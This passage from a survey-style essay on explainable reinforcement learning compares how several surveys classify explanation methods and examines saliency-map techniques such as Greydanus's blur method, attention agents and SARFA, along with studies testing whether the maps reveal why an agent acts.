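The same distinction appears in the other surveys. Three of Cheng and colleagues' levels are defined by what an explanation marks as important: a feature, a moment or a training example. The model level instead covers policies that are understandable in themselves. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless include work by Demircan and colleagues at this level. That work used sparse autoencoders to examine a language model. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that separates another network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. It can help to explain a language model, but it does not make the model readable in the way a small decision tree is.

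Qing and colleagues subdivide two of their categories by technique. They split agent models into self-explainable models and methods that generate explanations, and rewards into decomposition and shaping. Formal verification does not fit neatly into these groups because it establishes whether the agent satisfies a requirement, and a counterexample shows that the agent can fail but not necessarily why.

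Milani and colleagues' middle category has a different problem. It combines two targets, as its label, "learning process and MDP", accurately indicates. A reward decomposition describes what the robot expects now, while a list of influential collisions describes how it came to expect that. Someone deciding whether to trust the robot could need the decomposition and have no use for the list.

Subcategories based on technique are useful to someone who wants to build a method, and a taxonomy can use different principles at different levels. But if the principle changes without notice, readers cannot tell whether two neighbouring categories serve different needs or the same need in different ways. Saulières keeps the principles separate by asking first what a method explains and then how it provides the explanation.

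## Classifying by the question the explanation answers

People who want an explanation usually have a question in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) draws on social science research about how people explain things to one another. It recommends treating explanation as a series of questions and answers, spoken or visual, with each answer limited to what is relevant to the question. If that is right, a taxonomy should start from what someone wants to know. The city official and the bystander at the crossing would then look in different parts of the taxonomy, whichever algorithm produces the answers.

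### What is explained, and how

Saulières distinguishes three things a method can explain: the policy as a whole, a sequence of interactions between the agent and its environment, and a single action in a single state. For the robot, these are how it behaves in general, how one delivery went, and why it drove forward in front of the car. The taxonomy then divides the methods for each of the three by how they explain it.

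| What | How | Works | What the robot's engineer might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Interpretable policy | 88 | A decision tree that controls or imitates the robot |
| Policy | Policy summary | 29 | Clips of a few revealing crossings |
| Policy | Human-readable MDP | 49 | A list of nearby objects in place of raw pixels |
| Policy | Visual analysis | 10 | A screen with charts of actions, rewards and values |
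| Sequence | Counterfactual sequence | 6 | The same delivery, but with a left turn at the crossing |
| Sequence | Important elements | 4 | The moments that decided whether the parcel arrived |
| Sequence | Human-readable MDP | 3 | Each action described by its preconditions, cost and effects |
| Action | Feature importance | 54 | The camera image with the car marked |
| Action | Expected outcomes | 31 | The 8 divided into 9 for delivery and −1 for collision risk |

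Four more works on single actions combine feature importance with expected outcomes.

The sequence level is unusual. Puiutta and Veith's grid would count an explanation of a whole delivery as local, along with explanations of single actions. But a customer whose parcel never arrived doesn't yet know which action to ask about. The EDGE method addresses this by learning to predict an episode's final reward and marking the time steps that matter most for it. In the video game Pong, it can mark the moments that led to a defeat. Alabdulkarim and Riedl's method lets the user propose a different action, continues from there with the agent's own policy, and compares the two sequences by the types of reward that influenced them.

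Only 13 works explain sequences. Saulières suspects this is because research on classifiers influenced the field, and nearly all methods there explain either one decision or the whole model. This is plausible, since the separate pictures a classifier labels don't form a sequence the way the steps of a delivery do.

### What the counts leave out

These numbers count entries in the taxonomy, and some papers have more than one. Saulières reports 176 works at the policy level, 13 at the sequence level and 90 at the action level (one more than the sum of the action categories). That makes 279 entries for a survey of just over 250 papers. Several of the double entries concern SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. SHAP explains an action when researchers apply it to one state, but it counts as a summary of the policy when they apply it to every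 state of an episode and plot the results.

Some of the works were not intended to provide explanations. They include eight on hierarchical agents, four on tree-shaped value functions, 11 on readable rewards or transitions, and seven on agents that represent their surroundings as objects and relations. Saulières includes them because they make part of the agent or its task readable. Without these 30 works, the interpretable policy category would shrink from 88 works to 76, and the human-readable MDP category from 49 to 31.

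Other counts are too low. The survey doesn't try to cover every work on saliency maps, although these already account for 32 of the 54 works on feature importance, and its selection of papers stops at 2024. The counts also don't measure how well the methods work, and few of the papers compare their method with another. These problems don't undermine the finding about sequences, because more than 200 works on policies and actions would remain even without the double entries and the 30 works with other aims.

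Some of the 49 works that the table places at the policy level make the MDP readable, which only partly explains the policy. A readable reward function, for example, doesn't show what the robot does at a crossing.

### From perception to goals and expectations

Saulières worked from the methods that researchers had published. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, started from the way people explain behaviour. They adapted a model by Böhm and Pfister, who had studied the causes people cite when they explain what they or others did. The resulting "Causal XRL Framework" has seven parts:

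- perception, which is what the agent takes in and infers about its surroundings;
- expectation, which is what others expect of it, such as a law or a courtesy;
- disposition, which is a temporary internal condition, such as a change in priorities;
- goal, which is what it is currently trying to achieve;
- action;
- event, which is something outside its control, such as a slipping wheel;
- outcome.

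Arrows between the parts show which causes an explanation can include. An outcome comes from an action or an event, an action from a goal, and a goal from a disposition. Dispositions depend on perceptions and expectations.

Suppose the robot delivers a parcel late. Its camera had shown someone in a wheelchair (perception), and the city requires robots to give way to wheelchair users (expectation). This made courtesy more important than speed for the moment (disposition), so the robot aimed to let the person pass (goal) and stopped (action). Hardly anyone wants to hear the whole chain, and people tend to shorten it. For most purposes, "it was late because it let someone pass" is enough.

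Most agents can't support an explanation like this because, as Dazeley and colleagues point out, an ordinary agent has one fixed goal and so no choice of goal to explain. They therefore offer a simplified framework with only perception, action and outcome, in which perception leads directly to action. This framework covers most existing XRL research, and they use it to divide the methods they review into those that explain perceptions and those that explain actions.

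The questions about a perception are what the agent perceived, how this contributed to its action, why it didn't lead to a different action, what would have had to look different for the agent to act differently, and how the perception affected the outcome. The questions about an action are similar, but they concern the future and the past more than the present scene. They include how the action affected the outcome and what earlier behaviour would have led to a different choice.

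In 2021, little research covered the rest of the full framework. Dazeley and colleagues found a few early attempts to compare actions on different objectives, which would allow explanations such as "left was faster, but forward was safer". They knew of no work that explained a reinforcement learning agent's changes of disposition, its responses to unplanned events, or the social expectations it was following. The framework is therefore more useful for identifying missing research than for classifying existing methods.

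### Levels for different listeners

The framework also assigns its parts to levels of explanation. These come from Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations*, and depend on how much intention an explanation attributes to the agent. If the robot stops on a pavement, the levels might give these answers:

| Level | What it refers to | Possible answer |
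|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Reaction to the input | There was a person one metre ahead |
| First-order | The agent's own goal or disposition | It was putting safety before speed |
| Second-order | What others intend | The person seemed about to cross its path |
| Nth-order | What others expect of the agent | People expect robots to give way on pavements |

A passer-by may be satisfied with the last answer, while an engineer looking for a fault in the camera needs the first. Dazeley and colleagues propose a conversation that starts at the highest level, where explanations are most general, and moves down one level at a time until the listener has no more questions. This way, nobody has to decide in advance what kind of listener they have.

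The system should skip levels if the question rests on a false assumption. For example, if someone asks why the robot didn't wait for a cyclist that its camera never detected, the right answer is about perception, and starting with social expectations would be misleading.

In an experiment by Anderson with 124 non-experts, people who received explanations of both perception and action understood the agent better than people who received one kind or none, but the combination was disproportionately demanding to take in. This gives some support to the proposal to give answers one at a time, but it isn't evidence that the proposed conversation works. In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues knew of no XRL system that implemented the whole framework.

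Starting at the top is also risky if the agent lacks the intentions that the explanation describes. Dazeley and colleagues themselves say that an agent without a model of its environment learns something closer to a habit than a goal. If such a robot stops for people only because its training punished collisions, "people expect robots to give way" would satisfy the passer-by but have poor fidelity. A system should therefore explain at a given level only if the agent represents the goals or expectations that level refers to.

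### Behaviour as the thing to explain

Suppose the city official wants to know why the robot often stops near people. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue in *BXRL* that existing taxonomies have no suitable place for this question. They combine the surveys by Vouros, by Milani and colleagues and by Saulières into five targets of explanation: actions, trajectories (single episodes), policies, objectives and learning. The official's question is about a behaviour, which they define as a pattern of actions that recurs across episodes. An explanation of one stop might depend too much on the details of that stop, and an explanation of the policy would include everything else the robot does.

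Their best example is a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of all requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so there is nothing to explain about any single action, only the strange pattern across requests.

BXRL stands for behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning. It represents a behaviour by a behaviour measure, which is any function

m: Π → ℝ,

where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the real numbers. In other words, m assigns each policy π a number m(π), and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The measure may use only the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions, and it leaves out what happens afterwards. It can also be limited to certain situations, such as those with people nearby.

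In practice, one can choose a fixed set of observations and average the probability of the action in question. For the robot, an engineer might choose four scenes:

| Scene | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| Person one metre ahead | 0.9 |
| Person two metres ahead | 0.7 |
| Person one metre to the left | 0.3 |
| Person two metres to the left | 0.1 |

The measure is then m(π) = (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.5. It describes what the policy would do in these four scenes, even if the robot rarely gets into them, so the robot doesn't necessarily stop in half of its encounters with people. If most of the people it meets are directly ahead, it stops more often.

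A value of 0.5 could also mean the robot stops often everywhere. To check this, the engineer can subtract the average probability of stopping in similar scenes without people. If that average is 0.1, the difference is 0.4, and the presence of people matters a lot. If the average is 0.45, the difference is only 0.05, so the presence of people matters little and the official has asked the wrong question. Rachum and colleagues call measures like this contrastive. The simplest ones compare the probability of one action in two observations, or of two actions in one observation.

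Because the observations are fixed, computing m doesn't require running the robot again. If the probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters, one can also calculate how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower m. This wouldn't work well for a DQN robot that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, because its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and a tiny change in the network usually doesn't change them.

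The official's question becomes "why is m(π) high?" Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to answer it. The first would look for the training experiences that raised m. The second would divide m among the features the robot observes, such as the distance to the nearest person. The third would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings m to a chosen level, such as 0.2 instead of 0.5, and show the scenes in which the robot would have to act differently.

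The paper formulates a problem and proposes these three adaptations, but it implements none of them and reports no comparative test. It provides a driving simulator, HighJax, and an example measure based on six hand-picked scenes in which changing lanes or speeding up led to a crash. Rachum and colleagues track this measure while an agent learns to drive, but leave explaining its value to later work.

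Choosing the scenes is also difficult. One robot might stop three metres from a person and another at one metre. If all the scenes show people three metres away, the second robot gets a low score although it stops just as reliably. A policy may also act arbitrarily in situations it never gets into, so a scene that is informative about one robot may be uninformative about another. And averaging the probability of one action can't capture some behaviours, such as overtaking, which consist of several actions at different times. Rachum and colleagues think more complicated measures can solve these problems, but then someone has to make sure that the measure still matches what the official meant by "often stops near people".

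### Looking up a question

The main advantage of these taxonomies is that people can start from what they want to know. The customer with the missing parcel can look under sequences and the bystander under actions, without knowing what a gradient is or whether a tree is a surrogate. Software can help them find a method. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which covers explainable AI in general, describes a system in which a large language model matches users' ordinary-language questions to explanation methods.

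Stating the question also makes methods easier to compare. Rachum and colleagues complain that researchers often propose explanation methods without saying clearly what the methods are meant to explain. If two methods are both meant to show why the robot went forward in front of the car, researchers can at least test them on the same scene with the same listeners. But a saliency map and a policy summary may both be good without answering any of the same questions.

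However, one method can answer several questions. A decision tree, for example, can explain both single actions and overall behaviour. Saulières acknowledges this but puts all interpretable policies at the policy level, arguing that the readable policy is the main result and explanations of single actions only follow from it. Someone looking only under actions would therefore miss the largest category in the survey.

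Like trees, PolicyExplainer and *CausalXRL* (2026) each answer more than one question, so assigning either to just one would hide much of what it can do. PolicyExplainer, an interface that Saulières lists under visual analysis, gives an overview of the policy, displays individual trajectories, and answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions about actions. *CausalXRL* builds a causal graph of the agent's behaviour as a whole, and local models that let people work out what would have happened in a specific situation.

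The obvious remedy is to list each method under every question it answers, as Saulières does for some uses of SHAP. This helps someone looking for a method, but the number of entries under a question no longer shows what share of the research is devoted to it.

To use an index, people also need to know which question they have. "Why did the robot stop?" could be about the person in front of it, a delivery that went wrong, or something it does every day. The person asking may not know which until they hear a first answer, so one lookup will sometimes not be enough.

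## Methods that the surveys file in different places

If two surveys had the same categories under different names, a paper's place in one would tell you its place in the other. Anyone can check whether this holds, because the surveys cover many of the same papers. Milani and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues and Saulières all classify these five:

- Greydanus and colleagues (2018) made saliency maps for agents that play Atari games, by blurring parts of the screen.
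- Mott and colleagues (2019) built an attention mechanism into an agent, which also yields maps of the parts of the screen that matter.
- Topin and colleagues (2021) developed CUSTARD, which learns a policy in the form of a decision tree.
- Zahavy and colleagues (2016) grouped the internal activity of Atari-playing networks into clusters, and also made saliency maps.
- Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed EDGE, which marks the time steps that matter most for an episode's final reward.

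Two of the surveys also include a paper by Gottesman and colleagues (2020), who look for the recorded experiences that most affect estimated Q-values.

| Work | Milani and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus | Feature importance | Feature level | Action: feature importance |
| Mott | Feature importance | Feature level | Action: feature importance |
| Topin (CUSTARD) | Feature importance | Model level | Policy: interpretable policy |
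| Zahavy | Policy level: clusters; also listed as gradient saliency | Feature level | Policy: visual analysis; also action: feature importance |
| EDGE | Learning process and MDP: reward decomposition | State level | Sequence: important elements |
| Gottesman | Learning process and MDP: training points | – | Policy: policy summary |

The surveys agree on how to classify the two papers that are only about saliency maps and disagree on all the others. Misreading can't explain all of the disagreement. Milani and three colleagues wrote both their survey and the CUSTARD paper, so they were classifying their own method when they filed it under feature importance. Xinyu Xing, who co-wrote the survey by Cheng and colleagues, also helped develop EDGE.

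### A larger comparison

Six papers are few, but Milani and colleagues list 46 in their main table, and almost all of them also appear in Saulières's tables. Counting early and later versions of a paper as the same work, the two surveys match up like this:

| Category in Milani and colleagues | Policy in Saulières | Sequence | Action | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance (24) | 12 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
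| Learning process and MDP (13) | 5 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Policy level (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Zahavy's paper counts only under policy here, although Saulières lists it under action too.)

The two surveys agree fully on the methods that Milani and colleagues place at the policy level, but not on feature importance methods. Milani and colleagues write that feature importance explanations concern only individual choices of action, yet Saulières puts half of these methods at the policy level. Nine of those 12 are policies or surrogates that people can read, such as CUSTARD's tree, so most of the disagreement is about how to classify a readable policy.

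One of the other three is Hayes and Shah's method, which fills in sentence templates. Milani and colleagues treat its sentences as explanations of actions. Saulières files it with methods that group states, because its sentences can describe whole groups of states. Both classifications make sense, because "I turn left when the way is blocked" can explain one turn and also describe when the robot turns left in general.

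Papers in the learning process and MDP category fall under all three of Saulières's targets, so knowing that a paper is in this category isn't enough to predict which one he assigned it. He places predictions of what one action will lead to at the action level, but readable rewards and influential experiences at the policy level.

### Why the placements conflict

A method has several properties, and each survey gives priority to a different one. The most important are what the explanation describes, what form it takes and which technique produces it. A saliency map is easy to place because all three lead to the same category. It describes one choice, marks one image, and is produced by testing or tracking the influence of parts of that image. The surveys still disagree about subtypes. Milani and colleagues list the 2019 maps by Huber and colleagues as gradient-based, while Saulières lists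 them under attention mechanisms.

EDGE is harder to classify because it connects the steps of an episode to the reward. Milani and colleagues focus on the reward and group EDGE with methods that split rewards by type, even though EDGE marks moments in time rather than types of reward.

Cheng and colleagues place EDGE at the state level, and Saulières places it at the sequence level. These labels differ less than they seem to, because EDGE picks out states from a sequence. Cheng and colleagues also call EDGE a global explanation and contrast it with AIRS, a later method that finds the critical steps of one particular episode, whereas Saulières describes EDGE as explaining a given episode. This difference in scope probably arises because EDGE fits its model to many episodes and then scores the steps of a single one.

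Lazy-MDP, a method by Jacq and colleagues, adds a "lazy" action to the agent's task and uses the agent's choices to separate important states from unimportant ones. Cheng and colleagues put it at the state level because of this result, while Saulières groups it with human-readable MDPs because its technique is to change the MDP.

Gottesman's paper fits badly in both surveys that include it. It concerns off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a policy would do from data that a different policy produced. For example, an engineer might use recordings of the old robot's deliveries to estimate the return of a new policy. The method explains that estimate, and neither survey has a category for explanations of this kind.

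"Training points" is a fairly close fit, because the method traces a number back to data. Saulières instead groups the paper with summaries made of clips, presumably because both give the user a handful of recorded moments. He names the other 12 works in the group, but not this one, when he describes the purpose of these summaries in his main text. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss the paper, though their dataset level would suit it.

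The surveys also classify Dao and colleagues' record of influential states differently. Milani and colleagues place it under training points. Saulières says that it summarises learning but lists it as a policy summary, because the learning process isn't one of his three targets.

The surveys place Zahavy's paper differently partly because it contains two methods, clustering and saliency maps, and a survey that gives each paper one place has to drop one of them. Milani and colleagues and Saulières avoid this by listing the paper twice. Cheng and colleagues list it only at the feature level, which they define by the important parts of the agent's observation. But the work they describe there is the clustering, which they say captures how the policy unfolds over time. The saliency maps would have fitted their definition better, so the placement looks more like a slip than a difference of principle.

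### Is a decision tree local or global?

A decision tree can be a local or a global explanation, depending on how much of it someone reads. In the robot's three-rule tree, the branch "on a road, go forward" is a local explanation of what the robot did in front of the car, while all three rules together are a global explanation.

The size of the tree also affects what it can explain. In a balanced tree with 8,192 leaves, reaching an action takes 13 yes-or-no tests, because 2¹³ = 8,192. A person can follow 13 tests but is unlikely to read thousands of leaves, so in practice such a tree explains only single decisions.

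However, Milani and colleagues have a reason to keep even a small tree out of their policy level, because they want explanations at that level to convey plans and subtasks. The robot's three rules don't show that it first collects a parcel, then crosses the road and then looks for the door. "Global" can mean that an explanation covers every state or that it covers a long stretch of time. The tree covers every state but doesn't show the order in which the robot will meet them, while a recording of one delivery covers a long stretch of time but only a few states.

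Saulières classifies a method as policy-level if it covers every state. Milani and colleagues also require it to explain long-term behaviour. Neither requirement is wrong, but a survey that calls an explanation global should state which requirement it uses.

### Is a surrogate intrinsic or post hoc?

Milani and colleagues use both "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" to describe surrogate methods, which they say produce "an intrinsically interpretable policy through post-hoc conversion". Saulières puts all readable policies in one category, then divides it into 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate.

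Some methods are classed as intrinsic in one survey and as surrogates in another. Cheng and colleagues cite the cascading decision trees of Ding and colleagues, and rules by Soares and colleagues, as examples of self-explanatory policies. Saulières lists both as surrogates. PIRL, the method behind the readable racing-car program, is intrinsic for Puiutta and Veith but a surrogate for Saulières, who classifies it by how researchers obtained the program, not by whether the program drives the car.

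It seems best to record a model's readability, its origin and whether it controls the agent as separate properties, because control can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the robot's tree disagrees with its network in 50 of 1,000 test states. While the network controls the robot, the tree is a post hoc explanation and is wrong about the robot's behavior in those 50 states. If the engineer deletes the network and puts the tree in control, the tree becomes intrinsic and is correct in all 1,000 states, but the robot now behaves differently in 50 of them, perhaps dangerously.

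### How to test the categories

Some of these conflicts come from different principles, and others may come from vague definitions. To tell which, several people who did not write any of the surveys would have to classify the same papers independently, using each survey's definitions in turn. None of the three surveys reports such a test in its main text, and Saulières wrote his survey alone.

The share of papers on which two coders agree is not enough, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

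κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Of the entries in Saulières's taxonomy, about 63% are at the policy level, 5% at the sequence level and 32% at the action level. Two coders who picked levels at random in these proportions would still agree on about half of the papers, since 0.63² + 0.05² + 0.32² ≈ 0.50. If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

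If coders using Saulières's definitions mostly agree on where to place EDGE, and coders using those of Milani and colleagues mostly agree on a different place, then both sets of definitions are clear and the surveys sort by different principles. If coders disagree while using the same definitions, the published counts depend on who did the sorting. Such disagreement matters most for small categories. Saulières found only 13 works that explain sequences, so reclassifying five of them would change that number by more than a third.

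The test should also include plenty of papers that cover trees, surrogates or more than one method, because almost any of these taxonomies would look reliable on a sample full of saliency maps.

High agreement wouldn't by itself make a taxonomy useful, though. Coders would agree almost perfectly if they sorted papers by year of publication, but that wouldn't help anyone find a method that explains why a robot turns left. One could test usefulness separately by giving people a question and measuring how often and how quickly they find a method that answers it.

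### One taxonomy or several?

Shared categories would make it possible to combine the counts from two surveys and easier to tell which methods are competitors. But people compare methods for different reasons. Milani and colleagues propose two kinds of benchmark. One compares explanations of the same type, such as decision trees, which requires categories based on form. The other compares explanations of any type that serve the same objective, such as helping people predict a robot's behaviour, which requires categories based on purpose.

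A company with a finished robot needs to know which methods work without retraining, while a researcher who wants to improve gradient-based saliency maps cares mainly about technique. No single hierarchy can put both concerns first, so several taxonomies are reasonable, provided that people don't treat the categories of one as equivalent to those of another.

The surveys could still share one list that records separately what each method describes, what form its explanation takes, how it works and which model controls the agent. CUSTARD, for example, would be listed as describing the choice in every state and, through its individual branches, single actions. Its explanation is a decision tree, it works by changing the MDP during training, and the tree itself controls the agent. Readers could then sort the list by the property they care about.

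Saulières's "what" and "how" questions partly achieve this, but he arranges the "how" question under the "what" question, so a readable policy is still classified under only one target.

Classifying papers by their properties takes a lot of work and leaves room for disagreement. Four properties for 250 papers require 1,000 judgements, and some of them, like the scope of EDGE, are hard. It would be sensible to try the properties on a small sample first and keep only those on which independent coders largely agree.

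## Whether saliency maps show why an agent acts

The surveys classify saliency maps more consistently than most other methods, and the maps are easy to read. Whether a map supports the obvious explanation of an action depends partly on how it was computed. For example, if the delivery robot drives forward in front of an approaching car and the map highlights the car, the obvious explanation is that the robot went forward because of the car. There are three main ways to compute a saliency map.

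### Perturbation, gradients and attention

Perturbation methods change part of the input and measure how much the output changes. The simplest cover a square of the image with grey or black. Others blur a small area, hide many random parts and combine the results, or remove a whole object. Perturbation methods need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work on any agent. But the change can itself distort the network's output. A grey square, for example, adds colour and edges that weren't in the scene.

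Gradient methods compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Together, these gradients form the Jacobian. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computes them for both the state's value and the log-probability of an action, then marks every pixel whose gradient is larger than a threshold, ignoring sign. Grad-CAM, a variant, computes gradients only back to an inner layer that keeps the image's layout, so it marks regions rather than single pixels.

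Gradients are quick to compute, but they measure only the effect of tiny changes to the input, and those changes may not correspond to anything that could happen in the environment. For example, the robot's output might hardly change if the car became slightly darker, but change completely if the car disappeared.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built the saliency map into the agent. A vision network first condenses each frame of an Atari game into a grid of 27 × 20 cells. Each cell has a "key", which the agent uses to find information, and a "value", which holds the information. A second network, which has a memory, produces four queries. The agent compares each query with every key and turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the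 total so that the weights add up to 1. With only two cells and scores of 3 and 0, the weights would be 95% and 5%. For each query, the agent adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and these weights form the map. The part that chooses the action receives information about the frame only through the four sums.

Across 57 games, the median score of these agents was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a network without attention, so the built-in map did not lower performance overall. Mott and colleagues also set all attention weights below a tenth of the largest one to zero. Scores in four games stayed broadly the same, which suggests that the agent gets its information mainly from the bright cells. But the vision network also has a memory and mixes neighbouring areas, so a bright cell may contain information about something elsewhere or earlier in the game.

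### From a blurred patch to a score

The best-known perturbation method for agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It works in four steps:

1. Blur a small area of the current frame. Earlier frames, which the agent may remember, stay as they were.
2. Run the network again on the changed frame.
3. Compare the new logits with the old ones. Logits are raw scores, one for each action, which a softmax turns into probabilities.
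4. Repeat this for the other areas and colour each one by its score.

The blur fades out towards the edge of the area, so it adds no sharp outline. The frames measure 80 × 80 pixels and the method tests every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 extra runs for one map. If z_a is the logit of action a before the blur and z′_a the logit after it, the score of an area is

S = ½ Σ (z_a − z′_a)².

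Suppose the robot's logits for forward, left and stop are (2, 1, −1), which gives forward a probability of 71%. Blurring one patch changes them to (1, 1.4, −1). The differences are 1, −0.4 and 0, so the score is ½ × (1 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.58. The patch clearly matters, because blurring it lowers the probability of going forward to 38% and makes left the most likely action.

Suppose that blurring another patch lowers all three logits by 1, to (1, 0, −2). The score is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, more than twice as high. But a softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities do not change. The map would be brightest at a patch that does not affect what the robot does.

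Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. Mott and colleagues later applied the same blur to their own agents but compared probabilities, which don't change when all the logits shift equally. For a DQN, whose outputs are Q-values, an equal drop in all outputs means that the predicted return is lower whatever the robot does. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't explain why the robot went forward instead of turning left. Greydanus and colleagues produce a separate map for the value of the state, using half the squared change in V.

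### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, a method designed to mark only what matters for the chosen action. In one chess example, a bishop move traps two enemy pieces. Removing the player's own queen makes every move worse, so older methods mark the queen, although it has no part in the trap. They also mark an enemy pawn whose removal makes a different move more attractive.

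SARFA deals with the queen through what Puri and colleagues call specificity. Let â be the chosen action, s the original state and s′ the changed one, and let P be the softmax of the Q-values. Specificity is the drop in the chosen action's share,

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

If all Q-values fall equally, Δp is 0. The pawn requires a second criterion, relevance. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the remaining ones before and after the change, and measures how far the two distributions differ by their Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are the same. It converts D into K = 1/(1 + D), so K is small if the change mainly reshuffles the other actions. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

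S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

If the logits in the robot example were Q-values, the first patch would have Δp = 0.32 and K = 0.99, for a score of 0.49. The second patch, which lowered every value by 1, would score 0.

The relevance criterion can also give an important feature a low score. In front of the car, the robot's Q-values for forward, left and stop are 8, 6 and −10. Suppose blurring the car makes the scene look like quiet pavement, with values of 8, 7.5 and 7. The value of going forward stays the same, while the value of stopping rises by 17. Δp is 0.37, but K drops to 0.16, so the car scores only 0.22 instead of the 0.54 it would get with K = 1. An explanation of why the robot didn't stop needs to mention the car, but SARFA lowers the car's score because the car affects the value of stopping.

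Puri and colleagues name other limits of SARFA. It works by removing features, so it can't show that an empty square mattered. It also tests features one at a time. If the robot could detect the car either directly or by its shadow, removing only one might change nothing, and both would stay dark on the map.

To find out whether the maps help people, they gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, with or without a map:

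| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method (change in the chosen move's Q-value) | 25% | 102 seconds |

With either of the older maps, players solved fewer puzzles than with no map. (The paper's text describes the last method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its figures.) A map of a good move works as a hint, so the study shows that SARFA gives better hints, but not that the maps match what the chess program computed. Highlighting the pieces a grandmaster would point to would also help players, even if the program had found the move in some other way.

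### What saliency maps can reveal

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues. They trained agents to copy an expert player in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. Both kinds of agent played at or above the human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

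They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 11 chose the control agent and 15 chose the agent that relied on the planted cue. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the other. Each time, five couldn't tell. With the maps, 21 of the 31 also identified the planted pixels as the other agent's main source of information.

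This is a real improvement, although eight people still chose the wrong agent with the answer visible on the screen. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. The cue was also unusually easy to spot. As Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out, this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues checked their maps against a known answer. (Other user studies combine saliency maps with reward explanations or policy summaries, which makes the effect of the maps harder to isolate.)

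Saliency maps have also helped to find faults that nobody planted. Several of Greydanus and colleagues' partly trained agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps showed little response to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that an agent received zero rather than a penalty when a ghost caught it.

Mott and colleagues tested whether the regions their attention maps highlight also influence the agent's actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they pasted an enemy fish into the picture at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The map highlighted the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The fish was only an image, so it survived, and the agent turned back and fired again. The agent's reaction, as well as the map, is evidence that the fish mattered.

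### Claims that failed when researchers changed the game

Most researchers who used saliency maps did not test their interpretations with further experiments. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers that cited one of four saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took the marked areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three. For example, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet next to a familiar path. As they had predicted, the agent passed it by.

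Some of the other claims are hard to test because it is unclear what observation would disprove them. One was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and another was that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" near the end of a race.

Atrey and colleagues therefore propose that researchers make such claims in a fixed form, stating which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise and what behaviour this leads to. An experimenter can then change the game and check whether the saliency changes as it should if the claim is true. They did this with Toybox, a version of Atari games in which experimenters can edit not just the pixels but the game itself, such as the position of each brick. They trained one agent for each of two games and tried gradient, blur and object-based saliency maps.

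The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. Players destroy a wall of bricks with a ball, and a tunnel is a hole through the wall that lets the ball bounce above it and score quickly. Saliency maps often mark the tunnel strongly. If the agent recognises tunnels, the marks should move with the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, saliency on the tunnel became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

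The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might use the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues falsified the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, to varying degrees, usually because it died sooner. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern over time in each case, and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.29 at most). The saliency maps correctly indicated that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or which changes would reduce its reward.

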